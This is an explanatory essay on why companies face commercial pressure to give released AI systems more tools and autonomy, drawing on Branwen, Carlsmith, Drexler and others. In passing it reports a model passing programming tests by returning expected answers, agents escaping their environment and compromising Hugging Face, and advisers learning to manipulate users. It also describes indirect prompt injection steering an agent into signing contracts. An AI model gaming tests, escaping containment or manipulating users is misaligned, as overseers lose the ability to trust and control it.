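# Commercial pressure to give released AI systems more tools and autonomy

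## What it means to give an AI system tools and autonomy

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. In chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person types a question, the model writes an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. Since 2023, the companies that sell these models have also connected them to search engines, code interpreters, email accounts and web browsers, so a model's output can trigger actions outside the conversation. Some writers on AI safety had expected this because they thought buyers would pay more for a system that acts than for one that advises.

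A customer might type "find me a cheaper electricity contract" into a chat model. With no outside connections, the model can explain how fixed and variable tariffs differ and which lines of the bill matter, but it cannot look up today's prices. If the company offering the model connects it to a web search and a document editor, the system can compare current offers and draft an application for the customer to read, correct and send. If it also has a browser and the customer's passwords, it can log in, accept the new supplier's terms and cancel the old contract, and the customer may first learn of the switch from a confirmation email.

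All three versions could run on the same model. The version that only advises is tool AI, a system that gives information or advice and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. The version that switches the supplier is an agent, because it uses tools in a loop to reach a goal and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The version that searches and drafts is also an agent by most definitions, although the customer still takes the only step with consequences.

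### From text to action

A tool is an outside function that an AI model can call. The examples in OpenAI's *Function calling* include fetching the weather, looking up a customer's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It produces a structured request, and other software carries the request out. That software, called a scaffold or, by some developers, a harness, is ordinary code around the model that runs its requests, stores the results and prompts it for the next step.

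For the electricity customer the cycle goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the customer's request, together with a list of available tools that gives each one's name, purpose and inputs.
2. The model writes a tool call where it would otherwise write an answer, say a call to a tariff search with the customer's postcode and yearly usage filled in.
3. The scaffold runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the results to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
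5. The model writes a final answer or another tool call, and in the latter case the cycle returns to step 3.

Calling tools repeatedly lets a model do more than look things up. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a user asks about the weather without naming a city. The model first calls a location tool, which returns "San Francisco, CA", and then calls a weather tool with that city as the input. The developer supplied the two tools but no instructions about their order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which choose the order themselves, from what the company calls workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of model and tool calls in advance.

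A call that submits a binding contract and a call that fetches a price take the same form, a tool name and some inputs. Whether a call reads information about the world or changes the world depends on what the developer has connected to the tool, and anyone who wants to treat the two kinds of call differently has to do so in the scaffold.

The loop also creates a weakness that a plain chat model hardly has. Tool results come back as text in the same conversation as the customer's request, and the model may fail to keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, file or message, and an AI system reads it and mistakes it for instructions. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) calls this "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker never types anything to the system directly. A planted sentence on a tariff comparison site might lead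 an advice-giving system to recommend a bad supplier, but the customer could still ignore the advice. The same sentence might lead the version that holds the passwords to sign a contract.

People in the field do not agree on what "agent" means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process and tool use. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires "little to no human oversight", which would disqualify a system that stops for the customer's approval at every step. It seems better to leave oversight out of the definition, since otherwise one cannot ask how much oversight a given agent has. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome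 and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

### What a company can change after release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. Training a model is slow and expensive, but changing the other components is ordinary software work. A company can therefore keep building new systems around a released model, meaning a trained model already available to customers. Without further training, it can change which tools the system can use, which actions need a person's approval, and how long the system runs unattended.

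Reach is the easiest to change. In OpenAI's interface, the developer normally sends the list of tools with each request, so a customer-service bot that can only look up orders can start issuing refunds as soon as somebody writes a refund function and adds its description to the list. The developer can also reduce the system's reach by shortening the list or by sandboxing, which limits what the system can access (no internet, say, or only one folder of files) regardless of what calls the model writes.

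Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings that determine when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, needs a user's approval. In Manual mode, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve that one action. Another mode allows file edits within the working folder without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks some, such as those that go beyond what the user requested. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview with two existing models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Interactive sessions start in auto mode by default in recent versions, whereas they started in Manual in older ones. The company cautions that auto mode reduces prompts but "does not guarantee safety".

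Manual mode keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or perform some step before the process continues. In auto mode, another model does the routine review, so there is mostly no human in the loop.

How long a system runs depends on when the scaffold stops the cycle. Developers commonly set a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic caps the loop this way when it runs tools such as web search on its own servers. If the model reaches the cap, Anthropic returns a response marked as paused, and the developer's software can send the conversation back to continue. Under OpenAI's guide, an application can keep going for as many tool calls as the task requires. Longer runs cost more, and *Building effective agents* warns that errors can compound because each step builds on the last.

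In practice, these changes are often made together. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts and also makes the model less likely to stop for clarifying questions, so one keypress changes both how often the agent needs approval and how long it runs. It still helps to analyze them separately, because an agent that can only read tariff pages but runs all night poses different problems from one that can sign contracts but needs approval each time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything an agent can reach and "autonomy" for how independently it acts between approvals.

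### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They argue that this is a deliberate choice, separate from the agent's capability (how well it performs on tests of skill) and from the environment it works in. They also separate autonomy from tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with dozens of tools may check with its user before using any of them.

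Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. The last column below applies the scale to the electricity contract.

| Level | User's role | What the developer must provide | The electricity contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the planning; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | The customer compares tariffs and calls on the agent to explain a clause or total up a year's cost |
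| 2 | Collaborator | Either side can hand work to the other, with a shared view of progress | The agent collects offers while the customer reads contracts; the customer can take over the browser at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent runs the search and drafts the application, checks whether the customer prefers a fixed price, and revises on request |
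| 4 | Approver | Approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | The agent picks a contract and fills in the forms, stopping only for a login code and a yes before signing |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent watches prices and switches supplier whenever it finds a saving; the customer can read the log or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer at each, to show that the levels do not depend on a better model. The largest practical change is probably between levels 2 and 3, where the user may lose the ability to take the work back and can only send comments. Using information that was public in June 2025, they also classified real systems. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator (which works websites on a user's behalf) at level 2, Google's Gemini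 Deep Research at level 3 and the programming agent Devin at level 4. Their two examples at level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, were research systems.

The version of the electricity agent that searches and drafts is at level 2 or 3, depending on whether the customer can step in and do part of the work. The version that switches the supplier is at level 4 if it stops for confirmation before signing, and at level 5 if the customer can intervene only by shutting it off. Pure advice fits the scale less well, because Feng and colleagues classify agents, and even their level 1 assumes a system that can act when the user calls on it. A scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, covers advice with its "human support" level, where the system recommends and only the human decides whether to act. The higher levels are human in the loop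 (the system proceeds only on approval), human on the loop (it proceeds unless someone stops it) and human out of the loop.

A level describes a system's design, and users may exercise less control than the design allows. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, because people who are barely involved in a task tend to approve things less carefully. They make a related point about risk. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent can do so after one click from its user. A safety test that only measures whether the agent finishes the task alone would rate the level 4 agent much safer, although the two are about equally risky in practice.

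Autonomy is only partly separate from capability. For some tools, including those that control a desktop or a browser, Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful examples in the exact format the tool uses, and it reports that they call these tools more reliably as a result. So a company can add such a tool to an older model, but it may not work very well. The measure of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and classes it as level 5 if it passes some threshold of success. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until it passes. Under this procedure, a more skilled model would be classed at a higher level even if nobody changed the agent's design. Capability therefore seems to limit how much autonomy is worth granting, and developers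 and users choose within that limit.

One proposal is for autonomy certificates. A third party, such as a government institute, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database, for example, would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though minor updates might get a quicker review.

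A developer could ship the electricity agent at level 2 or level 4 on the same model, so capability alone doesn't determine autonomy. The developer picks the level with customers, competitors and possible accidents in mind, which is why the motives of companies that sell AI systems are worth studying. Does selling these systems create a steady pressure to move up the levels, and does anything offset it?

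## The view that agency pays, so tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on statistics and machine learning, made an early argument that commercial pressure favors agents. The essay is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen thinks this arrangement is unstable, because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. He gives two independent reasons. Agents are more economical, because they save the time and expense of having a person carry out each step, and they are more intelligent, because systems able to act learn more and answer better.

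### People as the slowest step

Branwen thinks buyers want outcomes and value advice only as a means to them. Autonomous agents, he writes, "are what we and the free market want". A trader would rather have the profit than an excellent tip about a stock to hold for a few microseconds, a driver would rather be at the destination than know the route, and an electricity customer would rather have a lower bill than a table of tariffs.

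A person who has to approve or carry out each step slows the whole process down, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. Suppose people take up a fraction h of the time a job needs and software takes the rest. If the software becomes s times faster and the people don't, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s gets, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/h. If people account for half the time (h = 0.5), the job can go at most twice as fast, and if they account for a tenth (h = 0.1), at most 10 times as fast. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading. A human overseer responsible for half the delay in each decision would limit the algorithm to twice its present speed, which he calls a crippling disadvantage.

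The table below follows a job that starts out at 600 minutes, of which a person spends 60 reading and approving.

| Speed of the software | Software's time (minutes) | Person's time (minutes) | Person's share of the total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 540 | 60 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 54 | 60 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 | 60 | 92% | 12.1 times |

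Removing the person who approves the software's decisions makes little difference with the original software, but if the software is 100 times faster, the business spends nearly all its time waiting for approval. Branwen therefore expects the pressure to grow as AI improves, until a company might accept an AI that is worse than a person in several respects because it is so much cheaper or faster.

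The person spends the same hour in every row, though, so removing them always saves one hour per job. The number of jobs the business could finish in a day rises as the AI gets faster. A household that needs one electricity contract gains only the hour, however fast the software becomes, while a broker with thousands of households waiting could gain a great deal. So a faster AI makes removing the person more valuable only where there is more work worth doing.

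The calculation from Amdahl's law also treats the person's hour as fixed, but it can be shortened. If the reviewer reads only the final contract and skips the earlier forms, the hour might shrink to six minutes, which would raise the maximum from 10 times the original speed to 100. A business can get much of the speed this way and still keep a person at the step with consequences. This is roughly level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, so the calculation gives a reason to move up the levels, but not necessarily to the top.

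Sometimes involving a person makes the results worse as well as slower. Branwen's clearest case is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. He expects people who supervise reliable machines to lose the skill needed to check them, like drivers who follow their GPS without thinking. He also saw signs that the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, was letting work pressure turn those pilots into people who approve the machine's decisions without checking them.

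Chess may be an unusually favorable case for removing people from decisions, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the computer can see the whole board. By contrast, a person who approves an electricity contract may know that the family is moving in March, and the agent may have no way of finding that out.

### When removing the person pays

Speed is not profit, and a fast process that makes expensive mistakes can be worth less than a slow one. Branwen grants this. He lists regulation, fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once among the things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and his prediction is only that buyers will prefer agents unless agents are "considerably worse". How much worse they can be before the preference flips depends on the case. A business gains by dropping a human approval if

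value of staff time saved + value of extra output > added probability of harm × cost of the harm

The right-hand side is the added expected loss, meaning the average extra damage per job once nobody is checking.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a broker's agent switches households to cheaper electricity suppliers, and a member of staff approves each switch. An approval takes six minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, so dropping the check saves $4 per switch. Without the wait, the broker can also serve more households, which is worth another $1 per switch. But staff catch wrong addresses, and without them the share of switches made to the wrong home rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Each of these mistakes costs $2,000 to put right, so the added expected loss is 0.005 × $2,000, or $10 per switch. A broker that has to pay all of it will keep the check, because dropping it gains $5 and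 loses $10.

A better model can change this even if a mistake costs the same. If dropping the check raises the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, the added loss is $4, and the broker does better without the staff. The broker breaks even at an increase of 0.25 points.

Whether the broker gains by dropping the check also depends on how much of the cost of its mistakes it bears. Suppose the error rates are the original ones, but the broker reimburses only $400 of each $2,000 and the stranger bears the rest in wrong bills and wasted days. Dropping the check then adds only $2 per switch to the broker's losses and leaves it $3 ahead, although everyone together is still $5 worse off. With these numbers, the broker keeps the check only if it bears more than half the cost of its mistakes. The stranger was never a customer, so they can't punish the broker by leaving.

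In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) compares this kind of mismatch to carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the benefit and other people bear most of the harm. Each deployment of an AI system may add only a little risk, but the risks accumulate across many systems and companies. He also points out that companies have reasons to be careful. House-cleaning robots that kill the family cat won't make money, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Boeing's losses were large partly because crashes are public and easy to trace to the manufacturer, whereas a stranger with a muddled electricity account may never learn that an AI agent caused the problem.

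Averages are also a poor guide when many mistakes can happen at once. If the broker's agent misreads one planted sentence on a comparison site, it may sign thousands of bad contracts in an afternoon. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated trading went badly wrong in 2012. He thinks it unsurprising that people struggled to step in before the losses mounted, since a firm in that business can't be profitable with many people in its loops. A firm that one bad day could bankrupt has reason to keep a check that loses money on average. It has less reason to worry about damage beyond its own worth, because others will have to bear the excess.

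### Whether acting makes a system better at answering

Branwen considers his argument about intelligence the more important of the two. A system that only answers questions has to learn from whatever data people give it, while a system that can act can choose what to learn from. If an image classifier has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, another random batch from the same source will be mostly dogs, and the classifier would learn much more by asking for cats. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning. On one toy problem that Branwen cites, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen examples, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if the learner picks them. For an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, that is about 100 examples against about 5.

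His larger examples are the Go program AlphaGo and YouTube. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict moves in recorded human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions no human had recorded. YouTube moved from predicting which video a user would watch next to a method that treats each recommendation as an action with later effects. The work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

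Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool AI can, since it can always decline to act and just answer, and it has other options as well. The best choice from a larger set of options is never worse than the best choice from a smaller one, so the best agent is always at least as good as the best tool. He says the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough future for exploring to be worthwhile. He admits that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

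The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but the systems companies sell are neither. A real agent may choose badly among its options, and each additional option gives it another way to make a mistake and gives attackers another way to exploit it through prompt injection. Branwen concedes that systems with more freedom to act are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

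Another difficulty is that he defines actions broadly. His list includes which parts of an input a neural network concentrates on, how long it computes before answering, and how large a step it takes at each point in training. A chat model with no outside connections already does plenty of this. Among the tools that companies actually add, a web search and a Python interpreter help a model answer better, but access to a payment account mostly doesn't. So the intelligence argument gives sellers a good reason to let a model look things up and calculate in a loop, which already makes it an agent in the sense used here. It gives them much less reason to let the model buy things without asking, and the case for that step rests almost entirely on the economic argument.

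### Carlsmith's premise about incentives

Carlsmith estimates the probability of a similar claim. His report divides the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans toward objectives) and strategic awareness (they understand reasonably well how gaining or losing power would affect what happens). The second premise is that, if so, there will be strong incentives to build them. He gives the first premise a 65% probability and the second 80% if the first is true, so the probability of both is 52%. He describes these estimates as unstable and wants readers to treat them as tentative.

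Carlsmith's 80% estimate rests mostly on the usefulness of agents. Selling a product or running an experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, and AI that couldn't do this couldn't do a lot of valuable work. Carlsmith agrees with Branwen that planning may help even a system that only supplies information, because it has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

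He gives some weight to the possibility that the available techniques will favor agents. Many jobs have little training data, and the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one general planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each job, even if a narrower system could have done the work. Planning might also arise as a byproduct of sophistication. A developer who trains a system hard enough on a passive task such as predicting text could end up with one that plans internally, without intending it or being able to tell.

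Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly than usual, to cover all of this. If people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. His 80% therefore includes futures in which customers want the work done at the lowest price and nobody specifically wants a planner.

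Carlsmith is also more cautious than Branwen about what abilities the work requires. His impression is that predictions that an AI will need some ability because humans use it have a poor track record. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need. A company might even automate a chief executive's long-term planning with several limited systems: one to propose plans, one to forecast earnings, and one to predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. People could do some of these tasks themselves and so keep a check on the rest. Eric Drexler, whom Carlsmith cites, expects specialized services like these to prevail. Carlsmith puts the chance that the premise is false at 20%, mainly because planning and strategic awareness together may turn out not to be that useful.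 But he also thinks it plausible that, as AI gets faster, the people in such an arrangement will slow it down and companies will automate their parts too.

By Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner, so a company could build one without giving it tools such as a browser. Elsewhere in the report, he describes this as controlling a system's circumstances, as distinct from controlling its objectives or capabilities, which are properties of the system itself. Running an AI on a computer without internet access, for example, prevents some kinds of hacking regardless of what the AI is trying to do. He compares this to paying a contractor named Bob for his work without giving him access to the company bank account, an arrangement that doesn't require Bob to care about anyone's money but his own.

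A restriction on an AI's circumstances is outside the model, so the company that imposed it can lift it after release. Commercial pressure to do so can last as long as the product is on sale. Carlsmith adds that such controls get weaker as systems get more capable, since a Bob who was good at hacking might get into the account anyway. He also says that tests are most informative when the system later works in similar circumstances. Good behavior without a browser is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will behave with one.

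Carlsmith doubts that people would keep such restrictions in place for long. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, confine them to a laboratory, and give them food in return for vaccine designs and business strategies. The chimpanzees have no wish to help and would take power if that got them more food. In a pandemic, or before a close election, somebody would still decide that the benefits of giving them more influence were worth the risk, and people who refused to take that risk would lose to competitors who accepted it.

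### Why one company's restraint may not hold

The broker example shows how this can work between companies. A broker that drops its human check and pays for only a fifth of the damage is $3 better off per switch, and can use that money to lower its prices. A rival that keeps the check must then accept thinner margins or lose customers.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines the same thing across a whole economy, in a story he labels hypothetical and speculative. Companies begin with AI that writes emails. People check its output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the companies drop the oversight "in the name of efficiency". After a year of getting good advertisements from detailed instructions, a firm finds it easier to just ask its AI for a new campaign. Open-ended tasks like this lead companies to give AIs control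 of bank accounts and other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose out to their competitors.

Hendrycks describes this as natural selection. AI systems vary, companies copy the ones that do well, and the traits that helped them succeed become more common, whether or not anybody chose those traits. He concludes that careful developers are not enough, because even if some build safe systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and draws heavily on his paper. But selection spreads whatever succeeds, so if agents with little oversight lose their owners money through botched contracts or lawsuits, the same process should favor supervised ones. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on something like Branwen's economic argument being true. Hendrycks adds an explanation of why a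 single company would find the pressure hard to resist.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it "makes business sense", users want it and investors are excited. Most of their evidence consists of announcements, such as a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such announcements are good evidence of what the companies meant to sell, but weaker evidence that customers would pay for it.

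In line with Carlsmith's point about byproducts, they also believe that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers may not get a docile tool even if they want one. One example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. But the model misbehaved within a task it was assigned, and a model that cheats on a test still can't send an email until someone connects it to an email account.

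Yudkowsky and Soares have little confidence in voluntary restraint. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they complain that even Anthropic, which a fair number of people consider a leader on safety, changes its commitments at the last minute when it finds it can't meet them. Their book calls for collective action instead, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

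Some people at the companies now see the race similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to the same article, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So one company can stop some of its work without waiting for the others, at least for a time and after a serious accident. Both the warning and the pause concerned building new models, so they don't show how long a company would withhold a profitable tool from a model it already sells.

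Competition doesn't always lower standards. Carlsmith gives the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where being first is worth a lot but companies still don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard. Liability could have the same effect on the brokers. If the law made them all pay the full $2,000 for a wrong switch, each would lose $5 per switch by dropping the check, and the careful broker would no longer be at a disadvantage.

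### Armstrong's different argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes an argument that sounds like Branwen's but works differently. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that someone asks a highly capable tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the available resources, which include the AI itself. If the AI is clever enough, a plan that lets it act directly will beat any plan that leaves the work to people, so for almost any goal the best plan is to make the AI an agent with that goal. The plan need not say this explicitly. It could be a complicated plan that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the AI often and always take its advice.

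One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite, such as make a million paperclips and stop, would not turn itself into an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that creates an agent. When others pressed him on where tools end and agents begin, he answered that the difference is clear at the extremes, and that it was still an open question how far his toy example applies to real systems.

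Armstrong's argument depends on a system that searches widely through possible plans and counts itself among the means. It doesn't depend on a market, so it would apply equally to a single government laboratory with no rivals. Branwen's economic argument doesn't require such a planner, because the motive comes from the people who buy and sell AI. It could hold even for software with no representation of itself. Prices and product launches can therefore be evidence for or against Branwen's argument but have little bearing on Armstrong's. Another commenter on Armstrong's post did raise the role of people, asking how to keep them from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

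## The view that bounded tools can deliver most of the value

Branwen was replying to a 2012 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the proposal, which was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He thought people should expect tool AI by default, because nearly all existing software worked that way, and he thought tool AI could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

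### Calculating without executing

Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and look again. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that differ only in their last step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action scores best on some measure, given the data at hand | The same |
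| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the other options that score well | Carry out the action |

Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose either version of step 2. Karnofsky's examples include Watson, the computer system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It answered on its own during the game, but could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He sees no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because neither step is an instruction to bring about a result in the world. He therefore distinguishes tool AI from "oracle" AI, which in most discussions has its own goals and answers questions while confined in some way.

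In an essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, since it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already searches for good answers without wanting anything. Yudkowsky's later *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* still treats Karnofsky's tool AI proposal as a type of oracle that makes plans and doesn't modify itself.

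His separation holds almost literally for current products, since a developer can have the scaffold show a tool call to a person instead of running it. But letting the scaffold run the call itself takes no more work. One commenter on Karnofsky's objection noted that a tool AI can fairly easily become an agent. Another listed trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where people had already handed over the last step for speed or skill.

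Karnofsky says little about ordinary buyers. He considers a race for power, in which a team builds an agent to get ahead of other teams. He replies that such a team would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy is security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be a fair answer about one reckless laboratory, but it helps much less with a thousand brokers who each drop an approval step because their customers like the lower price. He even describes how a tool could gain some autonomy. If it needs more data, its developers could let it skip particular human reviews of its requests once the process had clearly worked.

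### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, supplied most of the missing economic case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the observation that people pay for help with particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every skill an AI could have, but the economy needs a way to keep adding new services, and Drexler thinks increasingly automated research and development can provide it. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, which together could do anything a general AI could do without any one system having to do it all.

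He thinks this arrangement is also easier to control because developers can test components separately, ask rival systems to criticize each other's designs, and limit the information each component receives. He expects heavy optimization for a bounded task to narrow a system's behavior, since anything off the task wastes resources, and to leave it no spare capacity for planning world domination.

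To build one agent with all the same abilities, developers would have to create each of those skills and then combine them in a single system. Drexler saw this as extra difficulty with no benefit to customers. Large language models weakened this argument, because one general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that they had undercut it significantly, though not decisively. He still thought services made general agents less valuable, but expected people would probably build such agents anyway.

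Drexler titled one of his chapters "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The title refers only to agents that modify themselves and pursue broad goals in the world. He counts agents with stable, limited jobs as services. In a later essay, he gives travel planning as an everyday example. The AI proposes alternatives and advises on them, and its bounded task is to make the reservations. Such a system is a bounded service for Drexler and also an agent in the sense used here. He and Branwen therefore disagree less about whether software will act for people than about whether anyone needs software that acts without a fixed job.

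### Where people are worth keeping

Branwen's argument from speed assumes that the process has to wait for a person. Drexler replies that this is true of only one kind of human involvement. People who *participate* perform a step in the process and may delay it. People who provide *guidance* set its objectives and judge its results, and people who do *monitoring* watch for trouble and step in when they find it. Neither has to delay the process. In the Amdahl's law calculation, a job that needs 5.4 minutes of computing and an hour of human approval takes 65.4 minutes, but if the person spends that hour reviewing finished jobs instead, each job takes 5.4 minutes.

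Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, such as algorithms and training methods. He sets aside applications that act on the outside world, and the example of the electricity broker shows why those are harder. Suppose the broker's staff check one switch in ten after it has gone through. Checking then costs an average of 40 cents per switch instead of $4, and no customer waits. But the staff miss about nine in ten wrong addresses, and by the time they find one, a stranger's contract has already changed. Monitoring can replace approval where mistakes are easy to undo, but signed contracts are often hard to undo.

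Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones in competition outside the laboratory. He agrees that the need for speed will push people to give AI direct control of missile defense and high-frequency trading, because whoever refuses may lose. In long-term planning, quality matters more than speed and the stakes are higher. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so the person in charge can get most of the benefit and still make the choice. Human control of strategy also doesn't prevent a fast response. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy still allows for immediate retaliation. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

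Drexler's argument seems plausible for chief executives and generals, but it leaves a good deal of the commercial market open to more autonomous systems. Filling in forms, comparing tariffs and fixing bugs involve many small, quick steps, and few people would mind giving up control over each one. On this argument, a customer choosing a tariff has a reason to decide whether the household wants a fixed price, but hardly any reason to click through the application.

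Keeping the choice is also worth less if the advice is slanted. An adviser can learn to manipulate people if its developers train it on the results that follow from its advice, because results depend on whether anyone takes the advice. If V(a) is the value of following advice a, and p(a) is the probability that the customer follows it, then such an adviser maximizes

p(a) × V(a)

Drexler proposes training the adviser to maximize only V(a), the value of the result if the customer accepts. In a hypothetical example, supplier A would save a household $200 a year, but only 30% of customers would trust it enough to switch, while supplier B would save $120 and 90% would accept. An adviser trained on actual results weights the savings by the chance of acceptance, so it values A at $60 and B at $108. It will either recommend B or make A sound safer than it is, since A would be worth $180 at 90% acceptance.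 An adviser trained on V(a) compares $200 with $120, recommends A, and gains nothing by exaggerating.

The method doesn't deal with Armstrong's worry, because the plan that would work best if followed might still put the AI in charge. Drexler also doubts that the market will favor honest advisers. If sellers compete on how much customers like the advice, he expects appealing advice to win even where it does harm. So a company that sells only advice can also face bad commercial incentives.

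Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), when companies were already selling agents widely. In his proposal, competing models propose plans, people choose among them with help from other models, and specialized systems carry out bounded tasks with set budgets and limited authority. He sees the spread of products built from many components as support for this view, and he describes "agentic" workflows as a way to organize focused tasks. That description may well be right, but a product with many components can still run without a person choosing the plan.

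Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found a lot of this sensible in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026). In the same newsletter, he describes setting research agents to work before a hike and returning to reports that would each have taken him perhaps a week. These jobs fit Drexler's pattern because each was bounded and ended with a report for Clark to read. But he also expects to build "lieutenant agents" that assign work while he sleeps, so software would choose some of the tasks.

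### When services add up to an agent

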